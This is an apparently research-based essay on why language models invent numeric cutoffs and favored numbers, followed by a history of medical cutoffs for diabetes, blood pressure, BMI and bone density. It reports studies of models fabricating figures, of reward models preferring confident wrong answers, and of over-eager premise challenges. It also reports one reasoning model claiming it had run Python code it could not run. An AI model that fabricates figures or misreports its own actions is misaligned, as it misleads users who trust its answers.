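The survey is small and describes leaderboards as of June 2025. HELM, the evaluation framework behind one of the four, also contains tests on which "I don't know" is the correct answer, but its main leaderboard omits them. Some developers have begun to report other measures. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a point for each error, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right would earn −0.9 on average. They propose stating the penalty in the question itself.

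The claim that benchmarks shape model behavior has less support than the arithmetic of scoring. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use scores to choose training data, methods and the model they release. This is plausible, but they did not train otherwise identical models under different grading rules and compare how often each one guessed. The argument applies more directly to reinforcement learning that automatically checks answers against a known solution. If the check gives no reward for declining to answer, training itself rewards a guess with a 5% chance of being right.

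### What raters and reward models prefer

Much of a chatbot's reinforcement learning relies on people who choose the better of two replies and on reward models that developers train to predict those choices. Neither has an answer key to check the replies against. *The Polite Liar* argues that people often choose a confident reply with a slight error over an accurate one with hedges, because the confident reply seems more complete. The chatbot then learns to sound knowledgeable. The essay bases this argument on earlier research and reports no measurements of its own.

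In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models score hedged answers. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some correct and wrong answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A grader that knows the subject should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

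This is good evidence of a preference for directness, but directness is only part of what makes a cutoff persuasive. The experiment used one stock phrase and only answerable questions. It did not compare "the cutoff is 0.85" with a reply explaining that no general cutoff exists. The reward models were openly available and had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the leading companies may use better ones.

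Other results from the same paper suggest that developers can change such preferences. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging, and removed it. Afterward, each model favored the direct answer on questions it had originally ranked correctly and the hedged answer on those it had ranked incorrectly. Corrections can also go too far. An older reward model favored long answers to mathematics problems, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalized correct answers for being wordy. An explanation of why no cutoff exists, and how to derive one, is longer than a number and sounds less certain, so a reward model could score it lower for both reasons.

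OpenAI's preprint also cites evidence that training on preferences reduces certain hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognize a conspiracy theory more easily than a baseless cutoff for an obscure test, so this training may help least with numbers that few people can check.

### Questions with no answer to know

The theorem about rare facts assumes that each question has a single correct answer, which the model may or may not have seen. Birthdays fit this assumption, because everyone has one even if no document records it. A new fraud score may have no validated cutoff, in which case there is no fact whose appearances can be counted. The broader theorem about writing and judging still applies, because any set of statements can be defined as errors, including every number presented as a validated cutoff for that score. But the theorem gives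 no estimate of how often a model would make this error.

The scoring argument changes more, because "There is no validated cutoff" is an answer, and a grader with a correct key would give it the full point. Suppose that a cutoff exists with probability e, and that if it does, the model's best number matches it with probability m. Giving the number scores e × m on average, while saying that no cutoff exists scores 1 − e. If m is 5%, giving the number scores higher only when e is above about 95%. On a test where every question has an answer, e is 100%, so giving the number always has the higher average score. Right-or-wrong grading therefore doesn't have to reward invented thresholds, but it does when test writers leave out questions whose correct answer is that nothing is known.

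Experiments support treating the two failures separately. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. He measured each model's confidence in its wording by the probability it gave to the words of its answer. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.64 to 0.84 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It was much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones (0.54 to 0.67).

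Wagner then used questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption. Confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.58 at separating the faulty questions from the sound ones, so the models were about as confident on both. Simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal activity did better, at 0.69 to 0.73, which suggests that this activity contained some information about the fault that did not affect confidence. Asking a model whether the question's premise was sound gave scores from 0.43 to 0.67. These models are far smaller than the leading chatbots, and the result may not carry over. If it does, a filter that blocks low-confidence answers would catch misremembered cutoffs more often than cutoffs invented where none exists.

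### The assumption in the question

The question "What is the cutoff for this score?" presupposes that the score has a cutoff, and a model that replies with a number accepts that presupposition. Models accept many false presuppositions. In the audit of orthodontic advice, they accepted invented devices and protocols as real. A missing cutoff is harder to notice than an invented device because everything else in the question may be real.

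An experiment with medical exam questions comes closer to that situation. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) used 500 multiple-choice questions from a set based on American licensing exams and 490 from a set written for African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half of each set and mixed those questions with the intact ones. They told five models to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate, and the answer form had a field for abstaining. When the correct option was missing, the models still chose a wrong one about 70% of the time.

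The researchers repeated the test with an added rule that a model must abstain unless it was highly confident that an option was clearly correct. The table shows how often each model chose an option when none was correct.

| Model | American questions | With added rule | African questions | With added rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
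| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

The added rule reduced the average to about 48%. Grok 3 improved most but became less accurate on the intact questions, while the other four models lost an average of only 1 percentage point. Much of the original behavior was therefore avoidable with little loss of accuracy, although a great deal of it remained. The 70% figure is probably higher than the rate in conversation, because an exam question creates a strong expectation that one option is right.

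In a second part of the study, Handler and colleagues used open-ended health questions. Physicians had marked 181 of them as lacking necessary context but posing little apparent risk. The models answered between 73% and 96% of these without asking for the missing details. When a question lacked context but suggested a possible emergency, the rate of inappropriate answers fell to between 5% and 36%. Most questions about cutoffs probably resemble the first group, since they omit the population and contain nothing alarming. A weakness of the grading is that GPT-5.4 supplied the main ratings and also had the lowest overall failure rate, though a second model's ratings agreed with it fairly well.

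*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions that didn't specify what they referred to. The models sometimes asked for clarification, but of the 471 times they attempted an answer, they first stated an assumption or noted the gap only 27 times. Of all the attempted answers, 52% were wrong. A model that gives a cutoff without asking about the population is also making an assumption that the user can't see.

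Reasoning more before answering helps only modestly. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested about 13,000 claims, phrasing each in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting it. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were 2 to 11% more accurate overall than the same models without it. They still failed to reject 26 to 42% of the false claims, and they took a neutral position less often, which made their mistakes more decisive.

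The researchers also read 240 answers in which two of the reasoning models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, and most of those answers still built a confident case from small errors. About 12% of the 240 contained outright fabricated evidence, almost always when the user had demanded an article backed by evidence. A request for "the validated cutoff, with a reference" makes a similar demand, so it may be more likely than a plain question to lead to fabrication.

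### Models that push back, and when they shouldn't

Some newer models challenge bad questions much more often. Arena, a site that compares models, hosts results from BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions on software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models grade whether each reply challenges the nonsense. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, all models accepted such questions at least half the time until the later part of 2025. Anthropic's Claude models then pushed back more than 70% of the time, and later more than 90%, while GPT and Gemini models improved less. Arena takes the gap as a sign that particular training choices matter, which would mean that predicting text does not inevitably lead models to accept false premises.

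Yet Claude Opus 4.7, a later member of the same family, did worst when Handler and colleagues removed the correct option. The results are compatible because the model versions and tasks differ, but they suggest that rejecting an absurd question is a different skill from noticing that a sensible one has no answer. Questions about cutoffs usually sound sensible, so a high score on BullshitBench is weak evidence of how a model would handle them.

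Making a model challenge more questions can also lead it to reject sound ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested methods that make a model look for false assumptions before it answers. The methods that caught the most false assumptions also tended to reject the most true ones. Similarly, when Wagner told a model to check premises, it wrongly challenged 57% of the sound questions. Wang and colleagues labeled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false assumption in only about 13%. When they weighted their results by that share, answering the question directly scored best.

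A premise checker is a detector, so the rule for choosing a cutoff from prevalence and the severity of each error applies to it. At a prevalence of 13%, with both errors equally bad, an alarm is worth acting on only if it is at least 6.7 times as likely for a false assumption as for a true one. In one test by Wang and colleagues, which used questions built from a database of facts, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of false assumptions and 24% of true ones, a ratio of about 4. If whole questions behave like single assumptions, challenging the assumptions it rejects is worthwhile only if accepting a false assumption is at least 1.7 times as bad as disputing a true one. On questions about cancer, the same model rejected 96% of false assumptions but also 69% of true ones, so accepting a false assumption would have to be nearly five times as bad.

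An invented clinical cutoff could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary correction, though an invented cutoff for merging help articles might not be. The balance also depends on who is asking. Wang and colleagues note that false assumptions may be more common in medicine and law, where lay users know less. In two earlier collections of natural questions, 21% and 25% of the questions contained false assumptions. At those rates, the checker with web search would be worth using on the database questions even if the two errors were equally bad.

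## Where the particular number comes from

The incentive to guess explains why the programmer with the help articles got a number, but not why the number was 0.85 instead of 0.78. No study appears to have recorded which values models give when people ask for cutoffs that don't exist. The nearest evidence comes from invented revenue figures, "random" integers, wrong digits in arithmetic, and the scores models give to essays or to their own confidence. In each case, models produce a few values or digits more often than the task justifies, although these vary with the training, the wording and the kind of number the question calls for.

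### Memorized figures

The clearest demonstration comes from fine-tuning, which is extra training on specialized text for a model that has already been trained. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open, instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on 1,000 examples of financial writing they built from public material such as earnings summaries, and another on financial writing, 500 questions and answers about finance, and 2,000 calculation exercises.

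Each model then summarized the same 240 texts: 160 synthetic ones and 80 from American companies' annual reports to regulators. Half of the texts contained no absolute figures, although some gave percentages, so any sum of money in their summaries had to be invented. The original model invented a sum in 0.8% of these summaries (1 of 120), while the version trained on financial writing did so in 96.7%.

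The only performance figure in one text was a 142% rise in data-center revenue. The original model repeated it, but the financial version reported growth of 13% instead and added revenue of USD 1.3 billion and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million.

Many of the invented amounts recurred across summaries. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the financial version's summaries, whatever the input, and "USD 1033 million" in 28%. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97%. Li and Liu call this template injection. The words were much more regular than the amounts, which suggests the model had learned that a financial summary mentions operating cash flow and completed the phrase with one of a few stock amounts. The phrase "the standard cutoff is" also needs a number to complete it.

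The version trained with calculation exercises repeated different amounts. "USD 3.3 billion" almost disappeared, while "USD 1011 million", which the first version never used, appeared in half of the summaries. The training mix therefore affected which amounts the model produced. Li and Liu did not trace the amounts to particular training examples, but the repetition makes memorization a reasonable inference. They also set the models to output the most probable token at every step, whereas a chatbot usually picks tokens with some randomness, which would spread its answers over more values.

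The study sorts invented quantities into three levels by how hard they are to detect:

- **Overt** quantities carry a currency marker, so a simple pattern search finds them.
- **Covert-explicit** quantities, such as a bare "1011 million", require software to extract the number and look for it in the source.
- **Covert-implicit** claims suggest a quantity without stating an amount, as in "maintained stable net debt", and require some understanding of the text. Unsupported percentages also belong here.

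An invented cutoff of 0.85 is covert-explicit because it is a bare number. The phrase "well above the accepted cutoff" would be covert-implicit. Both are harder to catch in a chatbot's answer than in a summary, because the chatbot's user has no source text to compare them with.

Li and Liu's software was unreliable at detecting covert-implicit inventions, the hardest level. It flagged 17.9% of the original model's summaries, mainly because they repeated phrases such as "remained stable" from the text. The counts of overt amounts are more reliable but also include some false alarms.

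### Competence and restraint

Li and Liu distinguish numerical competence, the ability to calculate correctly when asked, from numerical restraint, the tendency not to state quantities without a basis. On 50 financial calculations, the original model never came within 1% of the right answer, while a version trained only on calculation did so 32% of the time. But the original model almost never invented a sum of money, unlike the trained version.

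Training on financial writing made the model less likely to withhold a figure, and adding calculation exercises did not reverse this. The overall rate of invented amounts was 82.5% after financial writing alone and 90.8% after the full mix, which included the exercises. Li and Liu conclude that the exercises made fabrication worse because they teach a model to produce figures fluently without showing it when to give none. The breakdown by type of text supports a narrower conclusion.

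| Texts summarized | Original model | Financial writing | Financial writing, questions and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, without figures (80) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real, without figures (40) | 2.5% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic, with figures (80) | 0% | 58.8% | 95% |
| Real, with figures (40) | 35% (faithful copies) | 90% | 85% |
| All texts (240) | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |

The whole increase came from synthetic texts that contained figures. On the excerpts from real reports, the rate fell from 90% to about 78%.

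The full mix was also larger, at 3,500 examples against 1,000, so the amount of training could have mattered as much as the content. Li and Liu therefore trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It invented amounts in 64.6% of summaries, which suggests that the content was responsible. But on synthetic texts, this version repeated one sentence until it ran out of space. The repeated sentences mostly used figures from the text, which left less opportunity to invent any. Li and Liu accept that this makes 64.6% too low, but say it doesn't affect the 26-point gap between this version and the full mix. However, a rate that is too low must make the gap too wide.

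The study used one small model, one task and synthetic training data, whose uniform sentences may have encouraged stock phrases. The rate for the full mix is also 98% in the abstract but 90.8% in the tables. These problems matter for the claim about calculation exercises, but they could hardly explain the difference between 0.8% and 96.7% on texts without figures. It is unknown how far that result extends to the leading chatbots. Li and Liu suggest that larger models might retain more of their tendency not to invent figures, or might invent figures that are more plausible and harder to catch.

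### Favorite numbers

A memorized figure needs a familiar phrase to bring it out. Asking for a random integer shows what a model does when nothing in the question favors any answer. Earlier studies asked repeatedly and counted the replies, but Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probabilities directly from open models. For each integer n,

P(n) = (probability of writing n) × (probability of stopping immediately afterward)

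Without the second factor, the first digit of "17" would count as the answer 1. Ansari then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1 over the N integers in the range and measured how far they were from an even spread:

distance = ½ × (sum over all n of |P(n) − 1/N|)

The distance is 0 if every integer is equally likely and 1 − 1/N if a single integer gets all the probability.

Ansari compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, and all 15 chose numbers less evenly afterward. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance from an even distribution, which can be at most 0.967, rose by between 0.115 (SmolLM2-1.7B) and 0.831 (Google's Gemma-3-4B). Before tuning, Gemma had slightly less than a 1-in-30 chance of choosing 17. After tuning, when Ansari started its reply with "Answer:", it chose 17 with a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places. A common setting that discards unlikely tokens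 typically added only 0.035 to the distance, so most of the unevenness came from the models' own probabilities.

After tuning, the models still favored different numbers. On the range from 1 to 30, 17 came first in 14 of 33 tests of tuned models, and on 1 to 100, 42 came first in 13 of 33. Tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten of the 15 models and lowered it in five. Before tuning, Qwen3-1.7B chose 17 more than five times as often as it would have if every number were equally likely. Afterward it almost never did, and it put 99.3% of its probability on 15. If cutoffs behave similarly, two chatbots could each give a consistent answer and still disagree. Getting the same number every time may also show only that the model puts most of its probability on that number, which limits what repeating the question can reveal.

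Ansari tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters and relied on one main prompt. Answers also don't always cluster around the same numbers. The laboratory limits that Meyer and colleagues collected varied a good deal between requests.

*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) reports on 75,600 requests for random numbers, made to six models in seven languages, and found that the most common answers changed with both the model and the language. A model can also invent an account of where its number came from, as one of the six did, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In more than 60% of cases it proposed using a random-number function in Python. It could not run code, but it often wrote that it had run the function and obtained a result. Sometimes it worked from its own "birthday". It often gave up on using a method and picked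 a well-known number such as 42 or 73, and the number it settled on in its reasoning often differed from the one in its final answer.

### What single neurons can change

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, looked for the source of these preferences inside the network. Qwen3-4B strongly favored 17 on the range from 1 to 30, but on 1 to 40 it gave 17 in only 2% of replies. That share rose to 77% when Huang and Liu set the activity of one neuron to zero, even with wordings they had not used to find that neuron. A neuron is a small unit whose activity feeds into later steps of the calculation. Editing one neuron in each of two related models raised the share from 0% to 69% in one and from 15% to 95% in the other, but editing any of 100 random neurons with output weights of similar size hardly changed the probability of 17.

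So one small part of a network can determine which of many acceptable numbers the model produces. This isn't a general rule, because in two larger models no single neuron met the researchers' criterion.

In another experiment, a different edit to the same neuron changed Qwen3-4B's answer from 17 to 15. Huang and Liu chose this prompt for closer study because, of the 199 combinations of prompt and edit they had measured, only this one changed the most likely number. The two numbers were already close. Considering only whole numbers in the range, the edit lowered the probability of 17 from 60% to 49% and raised that of 15 from 40% to 51%. Most preferences were much too strong for such a slight disturbance to reverse. The study does not explain how training produced these preferences.

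### Small digits

*Benford's Curse* proposes an origin in the training text for one kind of preference. In many collections of real-world numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d as

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of numbers therefore begin with 1, and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The researchers found a similar pattern in a 22.4-terabyte collection of text used to train open models.

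They then gave six models seven kinds of mathematical problem, with answers chosen so that every digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often. The models wrote small digits too often. Mistral-7B often used 1 for more than 12% of its digits, compared with 10% for an unbiased model. The first wrong digit in an incorrect answer was even more likely to be small, which suggests that a model uses common digits when its calculation fails.

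To test whether the bias causes errors, the researchers switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favored the digit 1. This corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers, depending on the model and the task. But accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points in either direction, so the edit must also have made many correct answers wrong. On one task, it corrected 5% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, but the model's accuracy still fell slightly. This is modest evidence that the bias causes errors. The researchers do not claim to have shown that the training text causes the bias, which would require changing the text and retraining the models.

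The stock figures in the finance study fit the pattern well, since nine of the ten specific amounts and growth rates that Li and Liu list begin with 1. However, a few repetitive training examples could have produced the same list. Digit bias is also a poor explanation for a cutoff of 0.85, because only about 5% of numbers have 8 as their first nonzero digit under Benford's law. If a chatbot gives 0.85 for document similarity, the context must have outweighed any general preference for small digits, presumably because published similarity cutoffs are mostly in the upper half of the scale.

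### Round numbers

How language models pick random integers is an imperfect guide to how they pick cutoffs, because tuned models avoid round numbers when picking random integers. Before instruction tuning, the models in Ansari's study chose multiples of 10 about as often as they would if every number were equally likely. After tuning, they chose them only 12% as often as that on the range from 1 to 20, 6% as often on 1 to 30, and almost never on 1 to 100. A model that chose cutoffs this way would hardly ever suggest 0.80 or 0.90.

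Models tend to use a few round numbers when they state how confident they are. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Between 89% and 97% of the ratings were multiples of 5, which make up only 21% of the available values. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its ratings.

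These ratings contained some information, since they were higher on average for correct answers than for wrong ones. But the most common value was partly a default. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were correct. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of its answers, of which 85% were correct.

Models still gave mostly round numbers when the scale had unusual endpoints. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of ratings were multiples of 5. The share was 58% to 68% on a scale from 3 to 38, where some models often gave ratings outside the permitted range.

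Models that grade other models' work show a similar habit. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same replies on scales with different end points. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score 79% of the time. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it most often gave 7.0, for 58.5% of its scores. A 7.0 on that scale converts to 80 out of 100, so many replies lost marks because the top of the scale was an awkward number. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, however, the most common score was 4.6, so favored scores are not always round.

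Clear instructions can make a model rely less on default numbers. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent reply, then counted how many scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale still differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those on the 0 to 5 scale. The share fell from 65% to 3% for mathematics problems, but only from 97% to 72% for open-ended requests, where quality is a matter of judgment. If cutoffs work the same way, a default number will be hardest to change when the question gives the model little other basis for choosing a number.

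The habit also varies between models. Kim and colleagues tested 17 graders and found that the stronger ones were generally less sensitive to the choice of scale. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), a model called GLM gave marks that clustered around 0%, 50% and 90%, while a GPT model spread its marks fairly evenly. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that two Qwen models mostly gave scores near 10 out of 10 to solutions to research-level mathematics problems, whereas two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale.

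The contrast with random integers may arise because models imitate what people write in each situation. People expect a random number to look arbitrary, which 50 doesn't, but they usually give their confidence as a round figure. Ansari suggests that the data used for tuning may carry human habits of choosing numbers, but could not test this because the developers have not published those data. The psychological theory that Ansari compares the models with does not cover the avoidance of round numbers. Dai and Wang point instead to how often particular numbers appear in the original training text. The two explanations are compatible, and no one has tested either by changing what a model is trained on.

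Asking a model for a cutoff is more like asking for a score than for a random integer, so the cutoffs it invents are most likely to be round values that already appear in text about similar measurements, such as 0.8, 0.85 or 0.9 for document similarity. This prediction is untested, and it wouldn't help users spot a fabrication, because people choose round cutoffs too, such as the 0.95 in LangChain's filter. An unusual value doesn't show that somebody measured it either. "USD 1038 million" looks like a figure from a company's accounts, but it appeared in 14% of the financial model's summaries.

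## How medicine set, adopted and revised its cutoffs

People choose round cutoffs as readily as language models do, and medicine has unusually good records of how they chose them. Expert committees publish reports, so readers can look up the reasons for a cutoff and count the people who became patients when a later committee changed it. Some committees could draw on large surveys, while others had little more than a guess.

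### Blood glucose

Diabetes leaves too much glucose in the blood, which over years damages small blood vessels. Damage to the vessels in the retina, called retinopathy, is the complication most specific to the disease. Genuth, Palmer and Nathan explain in *Classification and Diagnosis of Diabetes* that committees therefore used retinopathy to set the cutoffs for diagnosing people who have no symptoms yet.

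Under criteria from 1979, American doctors diagnosed diabetes when blood glucose after an overnight fast reached 140 mg/dL. In 1997 a committee working for the American Diabetes Association lowered the cutoff to 126 mg/dL, or 7.0 mmol/L in the unit most other countries use. According to the CDC, the American public health agency, the committee had 17 members and relied on data from the Pima people of Arizona, from Egypt and from a US national survey.

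Researchers look for a cutoff in such data by ranking people by glucose, dividing them into ten equal groups and finding the group in which retinopathy becomes markedly more common. The lowest glucose level in that group is the candidate cutoff. *Definition and diagnosis of diabetes mellitus and intermediate hyperglycemia* (2006), a report by a World Health Organization expert group, gives the three results as 6.1, 6.0 and 5.9 mmol/L. Some of these people were taking drugs that lowered their glucose, but analyses that left out people with diabetes also gave figures below 7.0 (6.0, 6.1 and 6.4).

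The committee also wanted the fasting test to agree with the glucose tolerance test, in which the patient drinks a glucose solution and has their blood glucose measured two hours later. *Simplifying the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus*, an editorial in a journal for family doctors, explains that the old fasting cutoff of 140 did not correspond to the cutoff on the tolerance test, so some patients with disease severe enough to cause complications went undiagnosed. A fasting level of 126 corresponded better.

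Other evidence puts 7.0 within a wide range of reasonable values. In an 11-year study, new retinopathy became more common at starting glucose levels of 7.0 and above. In some populations, glucose levels form two overlapping humps, and the point where they cross offers another possible cutoff. Across 26 countries, this point ranged from 5.7 to 8.5, with a median of 7.1. The WHO group kept 7.0 but acknowledged limitations in both the data and the methods.

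The CDC expected the change to raise the number of Americans with diagnosed diabetes from 8 million to 10 million. Yet its estimate of total diabetes prevalence, diagnosed and undiagnosed, fell because dropping the glucose tolerance test excluded more people than lowering the fasting cutoff added. Among people aged 40 to 74, the estimate was 12.3% under the new fasting criterion and 14.3% under WHO's older criteria, which also counted people who failed the glucose tolerance test.

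Later studies disagreed about whether retinopathy has a glucose threshold. Tien Wong and colleagues (2008) examined retinal photographs from 11,423 people in two Australian studies and one American one, and found that retinopathy increased gradually with glucose. A cutoff of 7.0 identified between 15% and 39% of people with retinopathy. *Glycemic thresholds for diabetes-specific retinopathy* (2011) pooled nine studies with 44,623 participants and found a narrow threshold range, from 6.4 to 6.8. It suggested lowering the cutoff to 6.5, but the official figure is still 7.0.

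The two papers differ partly in which eye damage they count. Mild retinopathy also occurs in people without diabetes, so the 2011 analysis counted only moderate or worse damage. Wong and colleagues had also tried this and still found no clear threshold. Both sets of results are compatible with a curve that bends upward somewhere between 6 and 7, which would give a committee a range to choose from but not a single number.

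The 2003 change to prediabetes had weaker grounds. Prediabetes is a warning category for people whose glucose is high but below the diabetes cutoff. The American Diabetes Association lowered the bottom of its fasting range from 110 to 100 mg/dL. Its committee looked for the value with the largest Youden index for predicting diabetes within five years, but that index does not account for how many people would be labeled prediabetic.

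WHO's group refused to adopt the change. It objected to the purely statistical method and pointed out that the share of people with impaired fasting glucose would rise from 9.5% to 28.5% in the United States and from 10.6% to 37.6% in India. Among people aged 40 to 64, the change would add 13 million in India and 20 million in China. The added people were also at lower risk than those already included. *Progression From Newly Acquired Impaired Fasting Glucose to Type 2 Diabetes* reports that in an Oregon health plan, 8.1% of those who first tested between 100 and 109 developed diabetes, compared with 24.3% of those who first tested between 110 and 125.

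WHO's group admitted that any cutoff in this range would be "somewhat arbitrary" and suggested replacing the category with a risk score that uses the glucose level itself, but the category stayed in use. NEJM Clinician described the cutoff of 100 as widely adopted. A person with a fasting level of 105 has prediabetes by the American definition but normal glucose by WHO's.

### Blood pressure

The first trial to show that treating high blood pressure helps, in 1967, used a definition that included only a tiny proportion of the population, according to the University of Queensland's *How changing definitions of disease affects us all* (2020). The patients had diastolic pressures (the lower number in a reading) of 115 to 129. Later trials found that treatment also helped patients with lower pressures, and by 1993 the American cutoff had fallen to 140/90.

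In 1971 John Grimley Evans and Geoffrey Rose defined hypertension as the blood pressure level above which investigation and treatment do more good than harm. Their definition allows for the fact that risk rises continuously. Like the cost-based rule for choosing a cutoff, it makes the level depend on what doctors can do for the patient, so a safer drug would lower that level.

In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the cutoff for high blood pressure to 130/80. Important evidence came from SPRINT, a trial of 9,361 people aged 50 or over with raised cardiovascular risk. Those whose doctors aimed for a systolic pressure (the upper number) below 120 had about 25% fewer major cardiovascular events than those whose doctors aimed for below 140. SPRINT is strong evidence that lower pressure is better for such patients, but it compared two treatment targets,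 neither of them 130, and did not test who should be diagnosed.

Tulane University's *Almost 36 percent of US adults recommended for blood pressure treatment* estimates that the 2017 American guideline raised the number of American adults with hypertension from 74 million to 105.3 million. The number recommended for drug treatment rose less, from 72 million to 83 million, because the guideline recommended only changes in diet and exercise for most of the people it added. Another estimate, cited in *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* guideline on Chinese adults, has the share recommended for medication rising from 34.3% to 36.2%. *Blood Pressure Control and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that the American definition would have reclassified 5.6 million people in South Korea from "pre-hypertension" to hypertension.

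Europe kept its 140/90 cutoff for high blood pressure, including in its 2024 guideline. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) added a category called "elevated blood pressure", from 120 to 139 systolic or 70 to 89 diastolic, and changed the guideline's title to reflect that risk is continuous. The 2025 American guideline also kept its own cutoffs. The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) reports that 46.7% of American adults have high blood pressure.

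A blood pressure of 135/85 is classed as hypertension under the American guideline and as elevated blood pressure under the European one. Treatment differs less than the labels do, since the European guideline also recommends drugs from 130/80 for people at high cardiovascular risk if lifestyle changes don't help.

### Body weight

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters. Until 1998, the usual American cutoffs for overweight were 27.8 for men and 27.3 for women. They came from a national survey in the late 1970s, in which 85% of people in their twenties were below these values, so they were based on how heavy young Americans were rather than on health outcomes.

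In 1998 an expert panel of the National Institutes of Health moved the BMI cutoff for overweight to 25 for both sexes, with obesity starting at 30. The panel cited evidence that illness and death increase above 25, and the change matched the US cutoffs to WHO's. But the WHO committee that had used these values in 1995 called the method of choosing them largely arbitrary, since it amounted to inspecting a graph of BMI against mortality. Researchers at Dartmouth Medical School calculated that the new definition would add 29.5 million overweight Americans, an increase of 42%, according to Meetings & Conventions' *Health Beat* (1999). Together with new definitions for diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol, the new definition would raise the share of adults with at least one of the four conditions from 58% to 75%.

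The evidence for starting the overweight range at a BMI of 25 depends on whom researchers exclude. Katherine Flegal and colleagues (2013) pooled 97 studies and found mortality about 6% lower in the overweight range than in the normal one. The Global BMI Mortality Collaboration (2016) excluded smokers, people with chronic disease and deaths in the first five years, on the grounds that illness makes people thin. It found mortality 7% higher between 25 and 27.5 and 20% higher between 27.5 and 30. In 2004, a WHO group concluded that health risks begin to rise at a BMI between 22 and 25, depending on the Asian population. It kept 25 as the international cutoff but added 23 as a point for public health action.

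In January 2025, a commission of *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*, led by Francesco Rubino, proposed instead that doctors confirm excess fat by measuring it directly or by measuring the waist, and then check whether it is harming the patient. "Clinical obesity" means excess fat that impairs the organs or makes daily activities difficult, while "preclinical obesity" means excess fat without such harm. The proposal still needs cutoffs for waist size, and it can classify more people as having obesity. When Lindsay Fourman and colleagues (2025) applied the new criteria to 301,026 American volunteers, 68.6% had one kind of obesity or the other, compared with 42.9% by BMI alone. Most of the increase came from people with a BMI below 30 and a large waist.

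### Bone density

Doctors report bone density as a T-score:

T = (patient's density − average density of young adults) / standard deviation among young adults

In 1994 a WHO study group defined osteoporosis in white women as a T-score of −2.5 or lower, and a milder category, osteopenia, as anything between −1 and −2.5. It chose −2.5 because about 30% of women past menopause scored that low at the spine, hip or forearm, which roughly matched their lifetime risk of a fracture at one of those sites. This makes the number of women with the label similar to the number who will have a fracture, but they need not be the same women. Ethel Siris and colleagues (2004) followed almost 150,000 women for a year and found that 82% of those who broke a bone had scored above −2.5. (They measured density at the heel, finger or forearm, which predicts hip fractures less well than measuring the hip.)

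The cutoff of −1 is even harder to defend as a sign of disease. If bone density follows a bell curve, about 16% of healthy young women have a T-score below −1. Anna Tosteson, who attended the meeting that settled the definitions, told NPR in 2009 that the line had to go somewhere, the room was hot and it was time to move on.

The WHO group meant its categories mainly for comparing populations, but doctors soon used them to decide on treatment. Brooke Herndon and colleagues (2007) estimated that when the National Osteoporosis Foundation recommended drugs starting at a T-score of −2.0, the number of eligible American women rose from about 8 million to 14.8 million. In 2008, the foundation changed its recommendation for women with osteopenia to treatment if their ten-year chance was at least 3% for a hip fracture or 20% for any major osteoporotic fracture. Those percentages came from a calculation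 of what treatment costs and prevents. They apply to the United States, and other countries use different ones.

### Prostate-specific antigen

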